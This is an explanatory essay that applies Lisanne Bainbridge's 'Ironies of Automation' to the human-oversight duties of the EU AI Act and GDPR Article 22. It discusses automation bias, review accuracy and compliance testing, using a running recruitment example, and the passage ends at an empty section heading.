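# Bainbridge's Ironies of Automation and Legal Requirements for Human Oversight of AI

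## Bainbridge's argument that monitoring a machine can be an impossible task

Human oversight is a person's supervision of an AI system in use, with the power to question, override or stop it. AI laws rely on it to limit the harm these systems do. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires it for systems the Act classes as high-risk. But organisations often install a machine because it does a job better than the person who did it before, which makes it unclear how that person can check the machine's work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised this problem for automated industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) and concluded that the human monitor may have an impossible task. Critics of oversight laws still draw on her argument, directly or through later work.

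In debates about human oversight, the overseer is the person who supervises a system or reviews its outputs, and an override is the overseer's decision to depart from an output. A system has a human in the loop if a person must act before each decision takes effect. It has a human on the loop if it runs by itself while a person watches and can step in. Much of this vocabulary comes from arguments about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguished robots that fire only on a human command from robots that fire under the supervision of an operator who can override them. It also treated a weapon as fully autonomous if its operator supervised it so little as to be effectively out of the loop.

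The labels depend on what the loop is taken to include. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop is all of driving, but on the loop if it is only the control of speed and distance. Both descriptions fit the same car and driver, so one can tell little from the label alone about how much control a person has.

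Nominal review is review that exists on paper but has little chance of changing a wrong decision. European data protection guidance, which Spain's regulator, the AEPD, reproduces in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, requires review to be more than a "token gesture" and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. Bainbridge's argument is about competence rather than authority, which an employer can grant in a job description.

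### The ironies

Bainbridge worked at University College London and had spent the 1970s studying the thinking of process plant operators, by which she meant the people who oversee a plant. Her five-page paper, published in an engineering journal, argues from other people's studies and reports no new experiment. It appeared four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, which investigators traced partly to operator error. Strauch (2017), in a tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, recalls that managers, designers and regulators responded to the accident by calling for the removal of human operators from such systems altogether.

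Bainbridge defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. She first criticises designers who regard operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them. These designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. Usually the operator must watch the automatic controls and, when they fail, take over or call someone more experienced.

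Taking over requires skill. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with few adjustments, and the output changes smoothly, while a novice overcorrects and makes the output swing above and below the target. But physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how hard to act and when, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may be a novice again. When the expert has to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the process, and the situation calls for more skill than usual.

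Knowledge fades in the same way. People easily recall what they use often, and they come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing what happens. They do not retain classroom theory without practice. Bainbridge reported a worry that the first automated plants relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. This loss is usually called deskilling.

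Even a skilled operator needs a current picture of the plant. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Their mental picture consisted of predictions and partly made decisions, and it took time to build. An operator just summoned by an alarm has no such picture and must either act on minimal information or wait.

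Monitoring depends on attention, and Bainbridge relied on the wartime work of the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who set out in 1943 to learn why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his experiment, in which observers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Bainbridge took such studies to show that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they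 are.

The claim that people cannot sustain attention while monitoring is too strong. Mackworth found only a decline in detections, and he also found ways to prevent it. According to Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or abolished the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. Some critics hold that the decline is an artefact of the laboratory, and Hemmerich and colleagues mention a mammography study in which readers' sensitivity did not fall. They also cite realistic studies of automated driving and military surveillance in which performance worsened with time. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still count the decline among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, though its cause remains in dispute. The most useful finding for people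 writing rules on oversight may be that an instruction to stay alert probably does very little, while rest and feedback can help a good deal.

Reliability makes these problems worse, because operators get less practice when a system rarely needs intervention. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training. Monitoring them is also a poor job, since it is very boring but carries a lot of responsibility. Bainbridge knew of one plant where management had to be present during the night shift to keep the operators from switching the process to manual.

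### The impossible task

Rest, practice and better displays could ease every problem described so far, but Bainbridge's most quoted argument would apply even to an operator who was alert and had kept in practice.

1. The plant has automatic control because the machine does the job better than the operator, yet the operator must check that the machine is working.
2. If designers can fully specify the decisions, a computer will make them faster than a person can, taking more factors into account and applying more exact criteria.
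3. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly.
4. All the operator can do is judge the decisions at a general level (Bainbridge writes "meta-level"), as acceptable or not.
5. But if the computer is there because human judgement and intuition are not adequate for these decisions, the operator has no sound basis for accepting one and rejecting another.

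Bainbridge concludes: "The human monitor has been given an impossible task."

Bainbridge's conclusion that the monitor's task is impossible depends on the condition that the computer was given the decision because human judgement was inadequate. Firms also automate to save wages or to spare people tedious work, and in those cases human judgement may be adequate. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the authority that supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, quotes Bainbridge's passage at length but omits the sentence that contains the condition, so the conclusion appears to apply to all monitoring.

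Judging at a general level also has some value. A person who could never calculate the best valve settings for a plant can still see that a tank is about to overflow. This kind of check will catch gross errors but miss subtle ones, which is a serious weakness if the subtle errors are the harmful ones.

### From normal running to a failed takeover

In a hypothetical chemical plant, an automatic controller keeps a reactor at 80 degrees by adjusting a cooling-water valve, which is normally 40 per cent open. When deposits begin to block the cooling pipe, the controller compensates by opening the valve to 60 per cent, then to 80 per cent. The temperature display still reads 80 degrees, so an operator who checks it every few minutes sees no sign of the blockage. Bainbridge calls this "camouflage", because automatic control corrects for the fault and so hides the trend until the fault is beyond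 control.

Eventually the valve is fully open and the controller can't compensate any further. The temperature climbs and an alarm sounds. The operator last ran the reactor by hand a year ago and does not know that the valve has been slowly opening for hours. The operator does the obvious thing and cuts the flow of chemicals into the reactor. The reactor responds slowly, so nothing seems to happen, and the operator cuts the flow again. Now the temperature falls far below target. The operator restores the flow, and the temperature shoots past 80. After two such swings, the operator can't easily tell whether the readings reflect the original fault or the corrections, and every correction leaves less time for finding the blocked pipe.

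Some real accidents have followed parts of this pattern. Strauch, a former investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Boeing 747SP that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot steered against the imbalance with ever larger inputs until it reached its limit and disengaged, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive. The pilots regained control seconds before it would have hit the sea. In 2010 an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan. Operators in the control room in Edmonton, Canada, received alarms almost at once, but for more than 17 hours they took them for signs of a gap in the flow of oil. They twice ran the pumps to close the supposed gap, which pushed more oil out of the break. They called in their supervisors, who agreed with the wrong diagnosis. Over 800,000 gallons escaped. Strauch picked these cases because they match Bainbridge's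 predictions, and accident files leave out the takeovers that went well, so the cases show that the mechanisms are real but not how often they operate.

### Remedies and their limits

Bainbridge proposed remedies and named a drawback for most of them. An operator who must notice a rare event quickly needs alarms, even "alarms on alarms", but a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. She wrote that automatic controls should themselves check for unusual movements, such as the creeping valve, to prevent camouflage, and that they should fail obviously. Engineers of the time listed graceful degradation, a gradual loss of performance under strain, among the advantages of humans over machines. Bainbridge did not want machines to copy it, because a gradual decline is hard for an operator to spot.

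If a failure occurs and stopping is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Some failures, such as those in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, can develop within seconds, and only a reliable automatic response is fast enough. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the process. When failures develop somewhat more slowly, operators can gain time by using responses they have practised until no thought is needed.

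Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift to preserve their skill. She expected some readers to find this laughable, and said they should provide simulators instead. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training should teach general strategies. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes periodic tests of how operators decide without the system's support, an office counterpart to hands-on practice.

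If people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, one remedy is to have the computer make those decisions by methods, and at a pace, that people can follow, even when this is not the most efficient way. The operator can then trace a disputed decision back to the point of disagreement. However, the machine loses some of the speed and precision for which its owners bought it.

Bainbridge warned against keeping operators alert by making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. The EDPS checklist nevertheless recommends regular "anomaly injections" to hold operators' attention, provided that they harm neither operator performance nor the people whom the decisions affect. In the EDPS briefing's example, X-ray screening software inserts fictional threats into the images and immediately shows screeners which ones they caught and which they missed. This is compatible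 with Bainbridge's warning because it tests the screeners without casting doubt on the machine, and it gives them the kind of feedback that helped Mackworth's observers. Planting wrong decisions in a system's own output is closer to what Bainbridge warned against, unless overseers promptly learn which errors were genuine.

Bainbridge's conclusion contains a limit on her whole argument. She wrote that people who work without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers", but that they are less effective under it. Time pressure causes much of her operator's failure. A reactor operator has little time to build up a picture of the reactor's state, and cannot check whether the computer is following its rules correctly because the check has to happen in real time. A caseworker who reviews an automated benefits decision has the file and perhaps an hour to read it, and might be able to retrace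 every rule that the computer applied. But caseworkers' skills fade too, and if the agency bought the system because it judges cases better than caseworkers do, the caseworker still lacks a standard by which to overrule it. Bainbridge was writing about process control, and her paper leaves open whether the argument applies to this kind of review.

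## What the EU AI Act requires of human overseers

The AI Act, in force since 2024, applies the same article on human oversight to machines and to office decisions. The article covers high-risk AI systems, which are the permitted systems that face the Act's strictest requirements. Some are safety components of products such as medical devices. Others are standalone systems used for purposes the Act lists, including education, policing and recruitment.

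Suppose a retailer receives 300 applications for a head-office job. Software from another firm ranks the applicants, and a recruiter goes through the ranking and picks ten to interview. Under the Act, the software firm is the provider because it developed the system and supplies it under its own name. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, and the recruiter is the overseer. Neither company has to meet the Act's oversight duties until December 2027, because the EU postponed them in 2026.

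### The five abilities in Article 14

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy. The recruiter is therefore meant to catch errors that earlier testing missed. These are likely to be subtle errors, which Bainbridge's general-level check tends to miss.

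The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Either way, the provider must enable the overseer to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The recruiter must be able to understand what the software can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. Bainbridge argued that fading knowledge and limited attention make this difficult. A provider can supply knowledge, for instance by warning that it trained the software on applicants for shop jobs. But Article 14 does not require recruiters to practise ranking applicants by hand, and it does not limit how long they may monitor without a break. A ranking can also hide its own faults, much as Bainbridge's automatic controls did. If the software ranks a strong applicant 240th, it gives no warning, and a recruiter who reads only the top 40 files will not discover the mistake.

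The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. Mackworth's observers did no better when urged to pay attention, which is a reason to doubt that an on-screen reminder will help much.

The provider must enable the recruiter to interpret the software's output correctly, with whatever tools are available. Article 14 doesn't require Bainbridge's remedy, which is to have the computer make decisions by methods that people can trace. For example, the software might show that retail experience raised an applicant's score, and the recruiter could understand this without being able to reconstruct the rest of the ranking.

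The power to disregard, override or reverse an output is the part of Article 14 closest to Bainbridge's central argument. The recruiter has this power but no standard for using it. If the retailer bought the software because it predicts job performance better than recruiters do, she has little basis for preferring her own prediction. That is Bainbridge's "impossible task", but it is only part of the recruiter's job. Under the Act, her oversight is also meant to protect applicants' rights, and the retailer did not buy the software because it does that better than she does. She can see that it has marked someone down for a gap in employment, find out that the gap was maternity leave, and object on grounds unrelated to prediction. She can also take her time over the decision, which a reactor operator cannot.

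Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene or stop the system in a safe state. This fits Bainbridge's advice that a plant should shut down if stopping is simple and cheap. Stopping the ranking software is simple, but someone then has to read 300 applications. The recruiter may not have done this unaided for years, and Article 14 does not address the skill she needs to assess applicants without the software.

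### The two-person check

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The Act's explanatory text justifies this rule by the serious consequences of a wrong match (*Recital 73*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

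The same recital makes the check fairly easy to pass. One of the two people may be the system's operator, and it may be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically. The log would record that two people clicked "confirm" even if one of them never compared the faces. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to someone being detained or refused entry to a country.

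No such rule protects job applicants, so the retailer may leave the ranking to a single recruiter.

### What the deployer must do

Article 26 sets out the retailer's own duties as a deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The retailer must also tell applicants that it uses the system on them.

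"Support" could include enough time to read the applications, but Article 26 doesn't mention time or workload and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

Authority to override a system can also have little effect in practice. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (EDPS, 2025), the briefing that quotes Bainbridge's passage, describes an algorithm that Poland's public employment services used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could change the category, so on paper they had the authority that the recruiter has under Article 14. But they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

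### Being present and being effective

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricted some automated decisions before the AI Act. Its Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation that includes safeguards, or made with the person's consent.

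The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) rule out a literal reading of "solely" that would let an employer avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. The Article 29 Working Party, a body of European data protection authorities, introduced the "token gesture" test in these guidelines. Besides having authority and competence, the reviewer should assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's summary, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*. An employee who rubber-stamps automatically generated profiles does not take the employer outside Article 22, according to *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

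Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that taking part in a decision and overseeing it are different roles. They compare a human in the loop to a gate that every decision must pass, and an overseer to a switch that can change or stop an otherwise automatic process. In their view, a person counts as an overseer only if they are systematically prepared, and well enough placed, to reduce the risks substantially. A recruiter who approves the top ten names without opening a file is in the loop but is not an overseer. A colleague who approves no individual decisions may be an effective overseer if they compare the ranking with later hiring results each month and can have the software withdrawn.

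Baum and Laux conclude that good oversight under Article 14 may protect people better than the mere human presence that the wording of Article 22 seems to require. The token-gesture test narrows this gap, since it also requires competence and a real assessment. Their claim that oversight always stands outside the decision does not fit all of Article 14, because the two-person check is a required step in the decision. This does not refute them, since they say they offer a general taxonomy rather than an explanation of the Act's terms, but a lawyer could not simply read their definition into the Act.

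The recruiter has both roles, since she chooses who gets an interview and is also supposed to notice if the software is going wrong. A person who works with a ranking every day may become too used to it to criticise it, and some faults cannot be seen in any single application. She could carefully read every application from a woman and still not notice that the software ranks women lower on average. Baum and Laux suggest adding a separate overseer who looks for patterns across many decisions, and designing the system to flag where the recruiter's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

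The retailer may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if its recruiter is attentive. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) interpret the test as whether the final decision rested decisively on the score, even if the person making it had real power to decide otherwise. On their reading, the retailer and the software firm could meet every oversight duty in the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR if, in practice, the ranking determines who gets an interview.

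### Awareness of a bias, or less of it

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They mainly criticize it for requiring providers to enable awareness of automation bias without requiring anyone to reduce it. The European Parliament had earlier called for oversight, training and safe design to "overcome" the bias. Under the final wording, a software firm might do no more than put a paragraph about automation bias in the manual.

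The duty also falls on the provider, which has less control over the causes of automation bias than the deployer does. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions. The deployer sets the recruiter's workload, which affects how tired she is, and decides what happens to her if she disagrees with the software. If the retailer gives her four hours for 300 applications, she has 48 seconds for each, and better instructions from the provider won't give her more time. Yet Article 26, which covers deployers, does not mention automation bias.

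A breach would also be difficult to prove. Awareness is a state of mind, and it is seldom possible to tell from one bad decision whether bias caused it, since the recruiter may have had good reasons to agree with the software. Psychologists usually detect such biases through experiments with many decisions, and re-creating an employer's review process for a court case would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the provider told overseers and check the time stamps for suspiciously quick approvals. The duty to keep logs would then be important, although keeping them for six months may not be long enough for an applicant who learns of the problem late.

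To find that a decision was biased, a court would also need to know what the unbiased decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider treats a result as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate of 30 per cent is only 75 per cent of the men's rate of 40 per cent, so the result fails the provider's test. But interviewing one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the recruiter might reasonably attribute the difference to chance. EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's threshold either, because courts have tended to rely on context more than on statistics.

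Laux and Ruschemeier base their proposed remedy on the existing text. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and they argue that this word sets the standard for everything that follows. On this reading, measures to raise awareness must work, and providers must do more if awareness alone does not improve decisions. They extend the duty to deployers, arguing that the competence and training required by Article 26 should include whatever Article 14 treats as important. The reading fits the law's purpose. Its weakness, which a provider's lawyer would certainly point out, is that legislators wrote "remain aware" when they could have written "reduce". Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that the weaker wording may reflect how little researchers know about the causes and cures of the bias.

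They also want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, covering all relevant biases. They chose standards because they thought the Act was unlikely to be amended soon. The EU amended it a year later but did not change the wording on automation bias.

A provider worried about liability might push too hard against automation bias by filling the screen with warnings that its software's ranking may be wrong. The recruiter might then reject good recommendations and go back to hunches about who would fit in. The retailer would lose much of the benefit it paid for, and applicants whom the software had ranked correctly would lose interviews. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act, by naming only automation bias, may reflect a preference for human mistakes over decisions effectively made by a machine. An applicant rejected because of a recruiter's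 mistake might not share that preference.

Article 6 allows providers to decide for themselves that certain systems in the listed areas pose no significant risk, for example because the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Article 14 does not apply to these systems, although people can rely too much on them too.

### Testing for compliance

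An inspector could assess oversight with a checklist or an experiment. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, give example checklist questions, such as whether the overseer has been told about over-trusting AI, has had adequate training and has a stop button. A checklist is easy to apply, but the retailer could pass it while its recruiter approves the top ten names unread. Some employers have even less evidence of oversight, and IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* reports that teams asked to document it point to an organisational chart.

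The retailer could test what the recruiter catches by taking 100 old applications that a panel of experienced managers has already ranked, moving ten strong candidates far down the list, and asking her to review it. Suppose she restores four of the ten but also demotes eight people whom the list had placed correctly. Her review has made the list worse, with 14 people in the wrong place instead of ten, but a test that counted only her four corrections would miss this.

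These experiments need people who know how to run them, and the results may not apply to another job or recruiter. Langer and colleagues also ask how often an organisation should repeat them, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. They suggest combining the two methods by running an experiment when the checklist result is unclear. The panel's ranking is a judgement, so the right answer remains uncertain even with an experiment. But an experiment could show whether the recruiter notices errors that nobody disputes, which a checklist can't. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

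### What the EDPS asks of organisations

In a briefing, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) has given more practical advice on the conditions that the Act leaves to deployers. It asks organisations to provide decent working conditions, enough time for review, and training that includes examples of the system's failures. It also suggests that, for tasks that are not urgent, overseers record their own judgement before they see the system's output.

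This last suggestion partly answers Bainbridge, because it gives the recruiter an independent view to compare with the ranking. Doing it for all 300 applicants would use up the time the software saves. She could do it for a random 20, including some from the bottom of the list, which would give her some chance of finding the strong applicant in 240th place.

The May 2026 checklist from the EDPS is more specific and includes a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and rest periods after demanding decisions. Job descriptions should state that overseers may override the system, and overseers should be able to halt it without fear of reprisal. More than one person should independently review decisions that greatly affect individuals. Organisations should record and analyse every override, audit a sample of decisions, and reconsider their oversight arrangements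 whenever the system changes.

The checklist also proposes tracking how often overseers override the system and how many errors they detect. The override rate means little by itself. If a recruiter changes only one ranking in a hundred, the software may be excellent, or the recruiter may not be reading the files. The error detection rate is more useful, but calculating it requires knowing where the errors are.

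The EDPS wrote the checklist as a self-assessment for EU institutions and says it is not a formal compliance tool. The retailer could adopt it voluntarily. The EDPS also warns that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the organisation should fix it before putting it into use.

### The position in late 2026

The oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect a few days before that deadline, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Its preamble cites delays to technical standards and to the national authorities that will enforce the Act. A briefing by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lists employment among the stand-alone uses, so the December 2027 date applies to the recruiter's software.

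A provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the rules apply can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. The regulation also weakened a general duty on AI literacy, so companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Article 26 still requires training for overseers of high-risk systems.

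Harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's broad requirements into technical specifications that providers can use to show compliance. The human oversight standard was still a draft when DIN, Germany's standards body, published it for comment in August 2026. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes clauses on overload, the time available to react, awareness of automation bias, and testing for it. The testing clause might address part of Laux and Ruschemeier's criticism. The gap on the deployer's side may remain, because BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard as intended mainly for organisations that place systems on the market or put them into service.

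Public comment on the draft closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN. To save time, the European standards bodies have created an exceptional route that lets a draft skip its final vote if the consultation goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, under this route, comments from the consultation have to wait for the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route, any clause that psychologists objected to may be published unchanged.

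Official guidance is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk, and the Commission plans further guidelines on the duties themselves. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, issued its *Human oversight guideline* (December 2025) with practical recommendations to use until the standards are ready.

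Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to the retailer's hiring decisions. The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR too, but these were still under negotiation when the new AI Act dates became law.

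## Automation bias and whether reviewers catch machine errors

Article 14 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR both rest on the idea that a competent reviewer will notice when a system is wrong. Researchers have tested this idea on police officers, recruiters, social workers and programmers, with mixed results. Automation bias is only one of several ways reviewers can fail.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it. Suppose the retailer's ranking software fails to flag a qualification that an applicant invented. If the recruiter doesn't check it because she sees no warning, she makes an error of omission. If the software marks an applicant down for having no driving licence, and she rejects him even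 though the second page of his application lists one, she makes an error of commission.

A deskilled recruiter might make the same mistakes without trusting the software at all, because she no longer knows what to look for. A recruiter can also distrust the software too much, ignoring it even when it is right because she once saw it make a silly mistake. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Finally, a recruiter might trust the software about as much as it deserves but override the wrong rankings because she cannot tell its good outputs from its bad ones. Warning her about automation bias would not help, because she does not trust the software too much.

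### Green's survey of oversight policies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasise human discretion, meaning officials can depart from the algorithm's advice. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input, which generally means reviewers can override the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information.

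Green first concludes that the evidence does not show that people can do what these policies ask of them. Agencies can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions with nominal review. Discretion lets officials correct errors, but they often use it badly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges erred in the other direction by frequently overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations meant to support meaningful input sometimes led people to trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong. Automation bias also persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output, so Article 14's duty to keep overseers aware of the bias may not prevent it.

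This evidence is several years old, and some of the research on automation bias tested people who had little reason to try hard. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine studies used workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site, who earn more by finishing quickly. The tasks were unfamiliar to them, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested specialists on tasks like those in their own work.

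*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that who the reviewers were also mattered. Members of the general public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 per cent of cases, while cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did so in 3.9 per cent. The experiment measured only errors of commission, so either group might have done worse at noticing problems that the AI had failed to flag. Green's claim that governments adopted oversight policies without evidence is better supported than his suggestion that people cannot carry them out.

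### From the control room to the case file

Green also extends Bainbridge's "impossible task" from control rooms to decisions about individual cases, where agencies ask staff to check algorithms that predict more accurately than the staff do. This version of the argument assumes that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one, so it does not depend on time pressure.

A housing officer can predict whether a tenant will fall behind on the rent using only her view of the tenant. Deciding whether to overrule an algorithm's prediction also requires some idea of how often the algorithm is right about such tenants, and whether it has already accounted for the fact that worries her. If it has, she may count that fact twice.

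Some answers are much easier to check than to produce. It takes much longer to solve a sudoku than to check a finished one, and a benefits clerk can quickly confirm that a system has added up three payslips correctly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. But when a system predicts whether an applicant will be a good employee, nobody can check the answer this way, because the outcome hasn't happened yet.

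A reviewer can also help by using information the system lacks. She can do this even if she predicts less accurately overall, as long as she recognizes some of the cases where that information matters. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agents often found faults by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. Of the errors missed by whoever made them, the person often caught about as many as the lead agent did.

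Green's premise is therefore most plausible for predictions about people's future behaviour, where the reviewer has the same data as the algorithm and no answer to check against. Ranking job applicants is often such a task.

### When review lowers accuracy

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 900 right. A reviewer corrects 30 of the 100 errors (30 per cent) but wrongly overrides 45 of the 900 correct decisions (5 per cent). That leaves 900 − 45 + 30 = 885 correct decisions, so accuracy falls from 90 to 88.5 per cent.

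In general, review improves accuracy only if

error rate × share of errors corrected > accuracy × share of correct outputs wrongly overridden.

In the example, the reviewer corrects machine errors in 3 per cent of all cases (0.10 × 0.30) and wrongly overrides correct outputs in 4.5 per cent (0.90 × 0.05). To break even, she would have to correct 45 per cent of the errors, or wrongly override only 3.3 per cent of the correct outputs.

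The condition is much harder to meet if the system is right 99 per cent of the time. It then makes only 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, so a reviewer who corrects three of them must wrongly override fewer than three of the 990 correct outputs to improve accuracy. If she still wrongly overrides 5 per cent of the correct outputs, or about 50, she lowers accuracy even if she catches every error.

A cautious reviewer can do better than an active one. With the system that is 90 per cent accurate, someone who changed only obvious mistakes in 1,000 outputs might correct just 10 errors and spoil one correct output, raising accuracy to 90.9 per cent.

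The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which they seldom are. With the original reviewer and the 90 per cent system, review is worthwhile if correcting an error prevents more than 1.5 times the harm that a wrong override causes. At 99 per cent accuracy, it must prevent more than 16.5 times the harm. Review might then be worthwhile for a facial recognition match that could lead to an arrest, but probably not for sorting customer emails.

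### Recruiters and lenders

In 2023 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, as Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had already done sums and played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they picked good performers. Some professionals decided alone, while others had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those with advice which system they had.

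The professionals followed fair and discriminatory advice equally often, in about 55 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The advice still had some influence. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, while those advised by the fair system showed no such preference and those advised by the generic system discriminated against women.

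The professionals knew which system they had and earned money for picking good performers, not for being fair, so the experiment was not a pure test of whether people can spot discrimination. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Article 14 is meant to protect applicants' rights, but overseers are unlikely to do much to protect them if their employer rewards them only for picking good performers.

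In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found that advice had a much stronger influence. Their 528 participants worked through 1,526 hiring scenarios. For each, they had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90 per cent of the time. Previous experience of hiring made no difference.

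In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) had 294 people choose between candidates with the help of an AI that was biased for or against women. When the candidates were about equally qualified, participants followed its advice 70 per cent of the time, and only eight people noticed the bias. The similar qualifications probably explain much of the gap between the two studies. Nothing in the résumés contradicted the advice, so it could act as a tie-breaker, and few individual choices were clearly wrong. The discrimination was in the pattern of choices, which is hard for the people making them to see. This supports Baum and Laux's proposal for a separate overseer who looks for patterns across many decisions.

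### Staff who overrode wrong scores

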